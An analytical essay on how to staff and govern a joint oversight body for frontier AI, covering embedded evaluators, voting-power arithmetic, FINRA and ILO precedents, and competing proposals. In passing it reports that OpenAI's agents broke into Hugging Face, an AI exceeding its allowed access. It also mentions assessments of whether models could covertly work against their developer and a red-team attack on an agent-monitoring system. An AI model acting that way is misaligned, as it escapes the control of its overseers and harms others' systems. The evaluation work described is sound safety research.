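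The scheme had a record 160 participants in October 2025, after 43 joined during the year. They work part-time. If they all came one day a week, they would equal 32 full-time staff, or about eight if they came one day a month. Participants have done technical research on satellite navigation in aviation and helped develop a service for sharing threat data. Energy recently overtook finance as the most heavily represented critical infrastructure sector. Firms that can't spare the time can join the NCSC's looser *Cyber League*, which runs workshops and discussion groups.

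The NCSC's hosts rated more than 80 per cent of the secondees as valuable or better. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the hosts had helped to choose the secondees and got them free. It also doesn't test the hardest problem for AI, which is relying on staff lent by companies that the body regulates. The NCSC gives advice and helps victims of attacks, but it doesn't license or punish the companies that lend it staff. Their interests mostly match its own, because a bank and the government both want to keep hackers out of the bank.

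### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

The American counterpart, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, is looser. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched it in August 2021 with partners that included Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and AT&T. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2021) reported that it began with two tasks, fighting ransomware and planning for cyber incidents at cloud providers. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, wanted people to plan together in peacetime for their response "in wartime", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Teams Up with Companies to Defend Critical Infrastructure*. The Collaborative is only partly an integrated staff, because the companies' analysts contribute from outside the government office at its centre. They still work for their own employers, and CISA can't give them orders.

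That office proved fragile. No company had left the Collaborative and nobody had decided to close it, but on 25 July 2025 CISA's contract with ICF, a technology firm that supplied much of the support staff, expired because the Department of Homeland Security had not renewed it in time. One person familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive that the Collaborative went from more than 100 ICF contractors to 10.

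The Collaborative's state in 2026 is mixed. CISA's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the division that handles much of its wider outreach to industry to 62 positions, according to Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026). Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, objected that this division sets up the agreements that allow companies to share information. In May, however, the acting director, Nick Andersen, described closer operational work with industry through the Collaborative as a priority, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense*. His remarks don't show that the Collaborative has regained the staff it lost.

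CISA has meanwhile added to its advisory bodies. In July, Edwards (2026) reported in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* that the agency had created a framework of four types of advisory council, initially for two years. In its strategy for 2030, published in the autumn, CISA promises to combine the cyber defences of government, industry and foreign partners. A plan for carrying out the strategy is due within 180 days, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026). Councils are cheap to run because their members have salaries elsewhere, whereas an integrated staff needs money every month.

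### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have so far done the reverse, letting outsiders into their own offices. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving third-party evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". Sam Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would also give them "employee-like access". ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reproduced both posts. An embedded evaluator does the work of the monitoring and analysis teams, but she reports to her own organisation and can't give orders. The developer decides whether to act on what she finds.

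Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on 15 October that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them in public without revealing what they cover.

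Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

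METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies have given it free access to models. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it still needs the company's permission to be there. Both companies also choose their own evaluators, which critics regard as a threat to independence.

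Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel was imperfect. Krell replied that big banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Bank examiners also have legal authority, and the bank can't ask them to leave.

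An earlier visit to OpenAI supports his point about numbers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. More time seems to help. METR's *Updates* lists a later exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found a number of new vulnerabilities.

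OpenAI announced its own arrangements with four assessors on 16 November. The table draws on Mother Jones' account and on the terms that the blogger thezvi collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Four months; OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview |
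| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run; a broader second assessment depends on further agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

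These are serious organisations, and OpenAI is giving them access that outsiders rarely get. Depending on the task, the assessors can get source code, training data and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo's team of six will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

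But the assessors don't have employee-like access. As thezvi pointed out, they can't read the company's internal chat, and none of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, recalled seeing outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access during his last week there. He could not understand why, given Altman's public promise. Balesni may well have a grievance, and Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support their main complaint. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed.

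OpenAI justified the terms as a balance between deep access and the need for security and confidentiality, and presented the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House accord. The follow-up with Transluce planned for early 2027 suggests that the assessments are a pilot. If so, the access may widen, but nothing obliges OpenAI to widen it. To remedy this kind of dependence, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy propose putting a developer's money and model access into the same multiyear agreement, so that the developer could not quietly withdraw either (*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026).

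### Hiring a permanent staff

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has hired people outright from developers. Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI, became its chief technology officer, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became its chief scientist. Their former employers cannot recall them or decide their promotions. But a recruit may still own shares in her old employer, which she should sell or at least declare, and she may want to return there. Leung did not return to OpenAI when she gave up her full-time posts in September 2026. She stayed on as the Institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

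Government pay makes this kind of recruitment difficult, because recruits must accept much less than a developer would offer. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year and argues that Congress will not let civil servants earn that much. This is one of his reasons for preferring a private self-regulatory organisation, which could pay more. Full-time staff would report to its board and, he expects, become loyal to the organisation. Secondees on its drafting committees would keep the staff's knowledge current, and separate enforcement staff would audit the developers.

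A hundred such engineers would cost about $100 million a year in pay alone. Thomas would raise the money by charging companies that sell computing power. They would pass the charge on to their customers, so no single developer would have much financial leverage. The law would set a minimum and a maximum for this funding, and the guaranteed minimum would make the body less exposed to budget cuts than the Collaborative, although the body could still mismanage a contract.

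Thomas also proposes that each developer appoint safety officers, who would remain inside the company. The officers of all the developers would form a standing committee that could warn the organisation's board directly about new risks. He takes the model from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American power grid. Officers who sign off on safety evaluations might need a licence from the organisation, as actuaries and lawyers need professional credentials.

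If officers were licensed, one who signed a false result could lose her licence, and one whose company dismissed her for refusing to sign would keep it. The developer would still employ her, however. An actuary who falls out with one insurer can apply to hundreds of others, but there are few frontier developers, and they may not want to hire someone who has just stopped a rival's release. The licence would be more useful if the organisation itself hired people who had done this.

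Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three largest developers, want to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by late 2026 or early 2027, according to ETV Bharat, citing The Information. The authority would borrow parts of this design. It would have a chief executive and might test models itself, but it would operate independently of government control and so lack the supervisor that Thomas considers essential.

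### Rivals' secrets in one room

Developers have some experience of trusting one outsider with secrets they keep from each other. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. But METR doesn't build competing models, whereas a secondee from a developer returns to a company that does, still knowing, for example, that a rival's new training method worked.

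The usual answer is to divide up the information. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that METR's team at Anthropic keeps its material from the rest of METR, even from researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic also withholds its model architecture from the evaluators because they may work for other companies too. A joint body could let permanent staff handle the raw evidence and give secondees only a description of the failure. The engineer in the example about logs would still have been useful under this rule, because she needed to know what kind of records were missing, not whose model had produced them. If a failure arises from the training method, the description might have to leave out the cause.

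Competition law is another obstacle. Engineers from rival firms who discuss release dates or safety spending may help their employers coordinate, even if they mean well. Thomas therefore wants Congress to pass an antitrust exception for safety work.

Holding every developer's secrets in one place also attracts spies. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. METR has already had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Internal walls between teams also help with this risk, since an intruder who gets into one team's files doesn't get everyone's.

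### Staff who expect to go back

An examiner who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to treat it leniently now. She could describe a worrying result as "inconclusive" without doing anything improper, and it would be hard to prove her wrong. Nguyen and colleagues want conflict-of-interest rules that make evaluation a profession in its own right rather than a "waystation" to a job at a frontier company. They would support it with stable careers and with scholarships for people who agree to serve afterwards, an approach American intelligence agencies use to compete with private pay.

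This is a sensible aim, but it will take years, and most experienced people now have worked for a developer or could easily do so. Thomas's salaries would work sooner, though they may not match the shares that developers can offer. In the meantime, pairing a leader and deputy from different member groups is a cheap safeguard, because an evaluator who softens a finding has to get it past a colleague who has seen the same data and hopes to work somewhere else next.

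### Classified findings

Some findings will be too dangerous to share even within the staff. A test may show how a model breaks into a power station, or officials may know from an intercepted message that a foreign intelligence service is already trying the same thing. Industry 100 handles secrecy by requiring everyone to have a security clearance. This could be difficult for an AI body because many AI researchers are foreign nationals, who can't normally get an American clearance.

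Nguyen and colleagues would confine the problem to a small group with security clearances inside the intelligence community. The group would use what the government knows about threats to sharpen the tests, but the government would not write them. Findings would go out in three tiers: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of what the model can do. If a model could exploit flaws in hospital software, for instance, the public would learn that the model had failed its cyber test, and the developer would learn which tasks it had completed. Only the cleared group would see the working attack and the intelligence about who might use it.

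Nguyen and colleagues want these tiers in place before the first classified finding arrives, because secrecy tends to spread when nobody has defined its limits. But the tiers would divide a staff that is supposed to share its evidence. An independent researcher without a clearance might have to accept a government colleague's word that a model is too dangerous to release, and would be unable to write a useful dissent. At least one independent member and the head of the staff would therefore need clearances. Nguyen and colleagues also do not settle who would assign a finding to its tier. If officials do it alone, they can hide a result that embarrasses the government, such as a flaw in a model that the Pentagon has already bought.

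## How much weight government and independent members have

A member can hold many votes on a board and still have no power. In the mid-1960s the town of North Hempstead had 21 of the 115 votes on the governing board of Nassau County, New York, where 58 votes made a majority. The three largest voters had 31, 31 and 28. Any two of them could pass a measure, and one alone could not reach 58 even with the votes of every smaller member, so North Hempstead's votes could never change a result. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, used cases like this in 1965 to argue that the number of votes a member holds does not measure its power.

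### Two ways to measure voting power

Banzhaf's index starts from a list of every coalition with enough votes to win. A voter is critical in a coalition if the coalition would lose without it. A voter's share of the power is the number of times it is critical, divided by the total for all voters. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed another index in 1954. They imagined voters joining a coalition one at a time, in every possible order. A voter's share is the fraction of those orders in which its arrival completes the majority.

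Suppose an AI board has 15 seats (six for industry, four for government and five for independent members) and needs eight votes to pass a motion. If each group votes as a bloc, no group can pass a motion alone, but any two can, since even the smallest pair, government and the independents, has nine votes. Industry's two extra seats over government therefore give it no more voting power. The Banzhaf index counts how often a group's votes are needed for a coalition to win. Each group's votes are needed in its two pairings but not when all three agree, so each has one third of the power. The Shapley-Shubik index gives the same result, because the second group to join always completes the majority and each group comes second in two of the six possible orders.

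If the charter gives the government a veto, industry and the independents can no longer win together, despite their 11 votes. The three remaining winning coalitions are government with industry, government with the independents, and all three. The government is critical in each of them, while the other two groups are critical only when they are its sole partner. The Banzhaf shares are therefore 3/5 for government and 1/5 each for industry and the independents. The Shapley-Shubik shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, because the government completes a winning coalition whenever it joins second or third, which happens in four of the six orders. The veto roughly doubles the government's power, even though it has the fewest seats.

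The assumption that groups vote as blocs also matters, and it fits the independent members worst because they have no common employer to instruct them. If there is no veto and the five independents vote separately, while industry and government each vote as a bloc, then for each bloc or independent there are 64 ways the others can vote. Industry's six votes decide the result in 52 of these cases, the government's four votes in 12, and each independent's vote in eight, which gives industry half of the power.

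| Arrangement of the same 15 seats | Industry | Government | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three blocs | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Three blocs, government veto | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Independents vote separately, no veto | 50% | 12% | 38% together |

These are Banzhaf shares. Neither index takes account of what members want or how well they argue, so the figures describe a board's rules and can't predict its votes. Frontier developers are also rivals, so they would probably split over whether to hold back one company's model, but unite over a rule that raised costs for all of them. The risk shown in the last row of the table arises mainly in that second kind of vote.

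### FINRA's narrow majority

Several designs for AI oversight bodies borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*, part of its by-laws, requires "public" governors to outnumber those from the industry. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a brokerage. Thomas counts 12 public governors and ten from industry, but the number of public governors has changed. In September 2024 FINRA listed 13 public seats, an announcement of four new governors gave 12, and by August 2026 FINRA listed 11. Industry kept ten seats throughout. The board decides how many public governors it has, as long as they outnumber the industry governors.

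The by-laws also list the chief executive, who presumably votes, as a governor separate from both groups. With 12 public governors, 10 from industry and the chief executive, there are 23 votes, and a majority is 12. The public governors can pass a motion alone only if all 12 agree. If one of them sides with industry, the vote is tied 11 to 11 and the chief executive decides. If two do, industry has a majority without the chief executive.

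If the board loses one more public seat, the 11 remaining public governors can no longer pass anything by themselves, because a majority of 22 still takes 12 votes. They are half of the board and still outnumber the ten industry governors. If each group votes as a bloc, the public governors have 3/5 of the power on the Banzhaf index, and the chief executive has 1/5, as much as all the industry governors combined. A charter for an AI body should therefore require independent members to be a majority of all voting members, including the head of the staff.

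FINRA usefully weakens its industry bloc by reserving seats for firms of different sizes. A brokerage with five employees and a Wall Street bank often want different rules. Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors, with three of those seats reserved for small firms, one for a mid-sized firm and three for large ones, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). There are too few frontier developers to copy this directly, but an AI oversight board could reserve seats for start-ups or for developers of open-weight models.

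### The International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency that sets labour standards, has seated representatives of governments, employers and workers together since 1919. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employer and one worker to the annual conference. The Governing Body, which runs the organisation between conferences, has the same ratio, with 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers.

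If the governments voted as a bloc on a simple majority, they would need only one other group to win, while the employers and workers together would have 28 of the 56 votes, one short of a majority. The governments would therefore have 3/5 of the Banzhaf power, the same share as if they had a formal veto. But governments often disagree, whereas employers and workers each coordinate their votes. If the 28 governments each voted at random, the chance that the employers' bloc, with a quarter of the seats, would decide the result would rise from one in four to one in two.

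The ILO's constitution also protects the smaller groups when members are chosen. A government must nominate its country's employer and worker delegates in agreement with the most representative organisations on each side. If it sends only one of the two, that delegate may speak but not vote. This stops a government from tilting the vote by, for example, sending an employer delegate but no worker delegate. The Conference can also refuse to admit a delegate by a two-thirds vote.

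The ILO's arrangement has lasted for more than a century, partly because employers and workers watch each other, but disagreements between them can still block its work. In 2012 the employers' group disputed that the convention on freedom of association protects a right to strike, and the committee that examines countries' compliance could not agree on which cases to discuss that year. The Governing Body referred the right-to-strike question to the International Court of Justice in 2023.

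On an AI board, by contrast, the government members would come from one country, so they would be much more likely to vote together. The independent members would also have nothing like a trade union behind them, with its millions of members, research department and direct stake in the result. Seats for labour or consumer organisations would bring in people with that kind of backing, but they would represent their organisations and so would not be independent.

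### Power outside the vote

Members usually feel some obligation to whoever appointed them and have reason to avoid displeasing whoever can remove them. According to FINRA, its sitting board appoints the public governors from candidates its nominating committee proposes. This keeps politicians out of the choice, but it also lets ten industry governors help choose the public governors who are meant to outvote them. Removal can matter even more than appointment, because a member whose home organisation can recall her at any time may vote as it wishes without being told to.

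The chair's power comes largely from setting the agenda. Suppose the 15-seat board must choose between releasing a risky model to everyone, releasing it only to customers the government has vetted, and delaying it. Industry prefers full release, then vetted release, then delay. Government prefers vetted release, then delay, then full release. The independents prefer delay, but they would choose full release over vetted release because outside researchers can at least study a public model.

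Any two groups can outvote the third, so full release beats vetted customers by 11 votes to four, vetted customers beat delay by ten to five, and delay beats full release by nine to six. These majority preferences form a cycle, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the third option will win, provided that everyone votes honestly. She can therefore get any of the three results without casting a vote, just by choosing which option to hold until last. A rotating chair would limit this power, as would a rule that lets any three members reorder the agenda.

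A board with a majority of public members can still choose a chair from industry. FINRA's chair since 2025 has been Scott Curtis, the chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James, and the board re-elected him in June, according to FINRA (2026). An AI board that chose an executive from a frontier developer as its chair, even a well-qualified one, would have a hard time persuading outsiders that its independent members were in charge.

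Whoever funds a body can also influence it without attending its meetings. A funder could threaten to withhold money after an unwelcome decision. A fixed levy on the industry removes most of that danger, but a body whose income grows with the industry may still want the industry to grow. Whoever controls the staff can similarly influence what members know. If the board's industry members can dismiss the head of the staff, they have some influence over every test result that reaches the independent members.

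The right to publish a dissent is the easiest protection to give a member who expects to lose a vote. Woodall lost the vote on MetLife, but the company then used his dissent in court. The prospect of a dissent can also improve the decision itself, because the majority has to consider how its reasoning will look beside the criticism. This would work on an AI board only if the majority could not edit the dissent or delay it for months. Officials could still ask for narrow redactions where a detail would help an attacker.

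### What the AI designs propose

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, says the board "includes" independent technical experts and open-source representatives, but does not say they would hold a majority. An Axios interview, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, describes a majority-independent board with Turing Award winners (the award is computing's highest honour) and seats for industry, government and open-source developers.

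Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and would be consulted on the tests until the body had the technical capacity to write tests they had not seen. Both conditions give industry power beyond its seats on the board. A developer with a single vote could still bargain over every hard decision because it could stop submitting models. Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026), accepted the practical reasons for starting this way but wanted a precise timetable for making the system mandatory. Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and now chairs DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), so the plan no longer comes from the person in charge of building Google's models.

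The Treasury-backed plan would give the government more control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to develop it, and in July the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The body would follow FINRA's model and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). No published account gives the make-up of its board. Thomas points out that Congress has also used the model for the power grid, futures trading and horse racing, so Kahn is mistaken in describing the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to oversee self-regulatory organisations. The SEC has experience of overseeing such organisations but little expertise in testing models for cyber or biological threats. It can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" their rules, so the government could control an AI body's rules without holding any seats on its board.

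Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three. For example, a board could have eight independents and six industry governors, and pass rules with eight votes, subject to the supervisor's approval. If the independents vote together, they and the supervisor each have half of the voting power, and industry has none. Industry would still have a lot of influence, because its secondees would help draft the rules and its governors would help select the independents.

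The selection process is the most original part of Thomas's design. A nominating committee with an independent majority proposes a candidate, who takes a seat only if a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents both approve. The supervisor can veto an approved candidate but does not have to confirm her. Thomas hopes that this process will produce governors whom both sides respect. Three of the six industry governors can therefore block a candidate. This would probably make it hard for a forceful critic of the industry to win a seat, and an agreeable candidate with vague views might have an easier time.

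Repeated blocking could also shrink the majority. If two independents left and industry refused every replacement, the board would be tied at six to six. Letting departing governors stay until they are replaced could prevent this, and FINRA already does so for the governors its member firms elect. Thomas does not propose this, but he does protect sitting governors with staggered terms of more than four years and removal only by the board itself.

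Thomas also disagrees with Hassabis about what independent governors should be like. He thinks the board needs judgement, political skill and experience of challenging management, and compares the right candidate to an activist investor rather than an eminent academic. This seems right for a board that mostly reviews other people's work. A famous computer scientist may understand the model better than the other members and still be reluctant to accuse a former student's company of hiding something.

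Nguyen and colleagues put less trust in any board. They would separate three functions by their source of money:

- Neutral, non-industry money would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested". No AI company's money could go into this work.
- Industry would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that develops AI benchmarks.
- Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. For example, RAND's experience of classified research could complement a civil-liberties group's knowledge of rights.

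Nguyen and colleagues compare evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated. Under their plan, a developer that disliked a standard could not threaten the budget of the people who wrote it. But companies that paid for the shared tools could still influence the results by neglecting tools for inconvenient tests, because evaluators can measure only what the tools allow. Neutral funding is also hard to find. Money from Congress would make the standards depend on yearly budget politics, and many of the private donors who care about AI made their fortunes in technology.

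### The status of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Reports differ on whether the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) has launched, but the better evidence suggests that it was still a plan in early December 2026. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed only that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies had still not launched it nine days later, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that nobody had set out its enforcement powers and that The Next Web had not verified the report.

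The three companies first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. SAFA would write rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing before release and certify independent auditors.

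If SAFA's founders control its board, they will influence who may audit them. The companies discussed well-known people for the senior posts, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, Joe Biden's science adviser, though they had not formally approached everyone on the list. Respected leaders would help SAFA's reputation, but they would have little protection in a dispute unless the charter gave them fixed terms and guaranteed funding.

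SAFA would also decide which models count as "frontier", and Meta and many open-source developers would probably avoid its first round of evaluations. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he raises a fair question about who writes the rules. Excluded companies might save the cost of testing now but later have to meet standards their competitors wrote.

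| Design | Board | Main source of money | Government's hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Independent majority, according to Axios; seats for industry, government and open source | Industry | Federal oversight and some seats |
| Treasury-backed plan | Unpublished | Probably industry, as at FINRA | SEC as supervisor |
| Thomas | Elected industry seats, independent majority | Charge on computing power | Supervisor approves rules and budget, and can veto candidates |
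| Nguyen and colleagues | Reserved seats for allied governments and public interest groups | Non-industry money for standards, industry money for tools | No control over standards or tests; intelligence staff help sharpen test design |
| SAFA | Undecided | Unpublished, probably its founders | None planned |

### Whether an independent majority prevents capture

FINRA has had more public than industry governors and still attracts complaints of capture. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which looked at the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". FINRA had not labelled any, though SLCG thought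 that at least 13 qualified.

None of this proves capture. SLCG advises firms that litigate over securities, so it has an interest in finding misconduct, and a regulator may have good reasons to be cautious with a new power. There is also no version of FINRA with an industry majority to compare it with. But Bennett's criticism carries some weight because he used to run the enforcement he was criticising. FINRA's record does not support the claim that an independent majority is enough.

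Nguyen and colleagues describe one way such a majority fails, which they call "composition drift". Public members may acquire new conflicts of interest, or newcomers with different ties may replace them, so that the board's priorities shift while the seat count stays the same. The risk is especially high in AI because so many of its experts have worked for a developer. Paul Christiano, for example, is among the people discussed as scientific advisers for SAFA. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. He knows the subject extremely well, but he would not count as independent under any strict definition.

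For an AI board, disqualifying business ties should include shares or options in a developer and consulting fees or research grants from one. A professor whose laboratory depends on a company's free computing power also has something to lose. But if the definition excludes all these people, the board may have no one who can tell whether a technical explanation is nonsense. It might be more practical to admit a few experts with past ties, have them sell their shares, and keep the companies from controlling the nominating committee.

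Capture can also begin with the auditors a board relies on, so even a board with an independent majority could receive softened reports. At a California Senate hearing, Rif Saurous of METR said that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that the companies will keep working with them. A panel that advised Governor Gavin Newsom suggested in November that California license auditors and consider having officials assign them to companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Auditors who were guaranteed assignments would have less need to please the companies they examine.

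An independent majority is still worth having because it prevents industry from passing a weak rule on its own votes and makes a bad decision harder to excuse. But a board would probably lose less by giving up two extra independent seats than by giving up an independent process for choosing auditors.

### Whether a private board escapes political control

Thomas's case for a private board relies heavily on *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026. President Trump had fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, including Rebecca Slaughter, although the law allowed removal only for stated causes. Members of at least eight independent agencies sued over similar dismissals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. According to Sidley's *The End of the Independent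 Agency*, Chief Justice John Roberts held that protecting members from removal without cause violates the separation of powers when their agency exercises executive power. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed this protection.

The Federal Reserve kept its independence in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). A new AI regulator that tests models and punishes companies would resemble the Federal Trade Commission much more than a central bank, so Congress probably could not give its leaders the protection that Federal Reserve governors have.

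This also affects the government seats on a joint body. Before the ruling, a board might have included commissioners from several agencies in the hope that they would disagree. Now the president can dismiss most of them, so they are more likely to vote as a bloc. On the 15-seat board, four officials who answer to the same president are better treated as a bloc of four votes than as four independent members.

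Thomas argues that a private nonprofit board escapes this problem because the president has no power to remove its members. That is probably correct for his board, but a private nonprofit can still be treated as part of the government. Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, as a nonprofit outside the government. When its removal rules reached the Supreme Court in 2010, both sides agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes, and the Court struck down its members' double layer of protection from removal. The SEC appointed those members, whereas Thomas's board would choose its own. The first independent members of his board are more vulnerable to a challenge, because either Congress would name them in the statute or a committee that included political representatives would select them.

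Even if board members are protected from dismissal, the president can influence their work through the supervising agency. Under Thomas's design, that agency approves every rule and the budget, may edit rules, and can punish the organisation for failing to enforce them. Courts also limit how far a private body can make binding rules without such approval. A president who wanted a weak rule could replace the head of the agency and have the new head reject stronger drafts.

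Political interference is a realistic possibility. Thomas would build the supervisor around CAISI, where the administration had already replaced its first choice as director because he once worked for Anthropic. The next director resigned after about three months. Thomas accepts that any supervisor will follow the party in power, so he would let it edit rules only within the organisation's defined subjects, and would require public comment, written reasons and court review. Those limits would slow political interference with rules, but they would do less to protect appointments because the supervisor could veto a candidate without giving reasons.

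Politicians can also pressure the companies. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had to disable the model and negotiate. An industry governor whose employer was in that position might hesitate to vote against the administration, whatever the charter said about her term. Independent governors would be less exposed to this pressure if their employers did not rely on federal grants.

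A private board therefore protects its members better than an agency now can, but it protects their decisions much less. SAFA would have no federal supervisor to interfere with it, but also no agency to stop its founders from weakening a rule. The law could strengthen Thomas's version while keeping supervision by requiring written reasons for vetoing a candidate and setting a deadline for approving each rule. A supervisor that missed the deadline would have to explain the delay to a court.

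## Decision speed and the risk of error

A deadline on a supervisor limits only part of the time a joint body needs to act. Suppose the body receives a report that a released model will write working attacks on payment systems. Somebody has to notice the report and see that it matters (detection), then explain it to the people who can decide (briefing). Those people may have to ask their home organisations for a position (consultation). They then weigh the options and choose one (deliberation), and engineers carry it out (execution).

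| Stage | Committee | Integrated staff |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Waits for a developer, agency or outsider to report | Its own monitoring team may see the signs, if developers give it access |
| Briefing | A secretariat writes a paper for members busy with other jobs | The people deciding already share the case file |
| Consultation | Days or weeks if members need instructions | Little or none |
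| Deliberation | Short once the members are together | Short, unless every layer of staff has to sign off |
| Execution | Often quick, because the companies have agreed | Slower if the developer contests the order |

An integrated staff saves time mainly on consultation. A committee can save much of the same time if its member organisations send people with the authority to make commitments for them, as those in CAST do. Detection depends more on access than on structure, so a monitoring team without access to logs will probably learn of a break-in as late as a committee would.

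### A simple model of delay

In a hypothetical example, five members start work on the same question at the same time. Each takes an average of six hours to clear it, independently of the others. Their times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and a few are very long.

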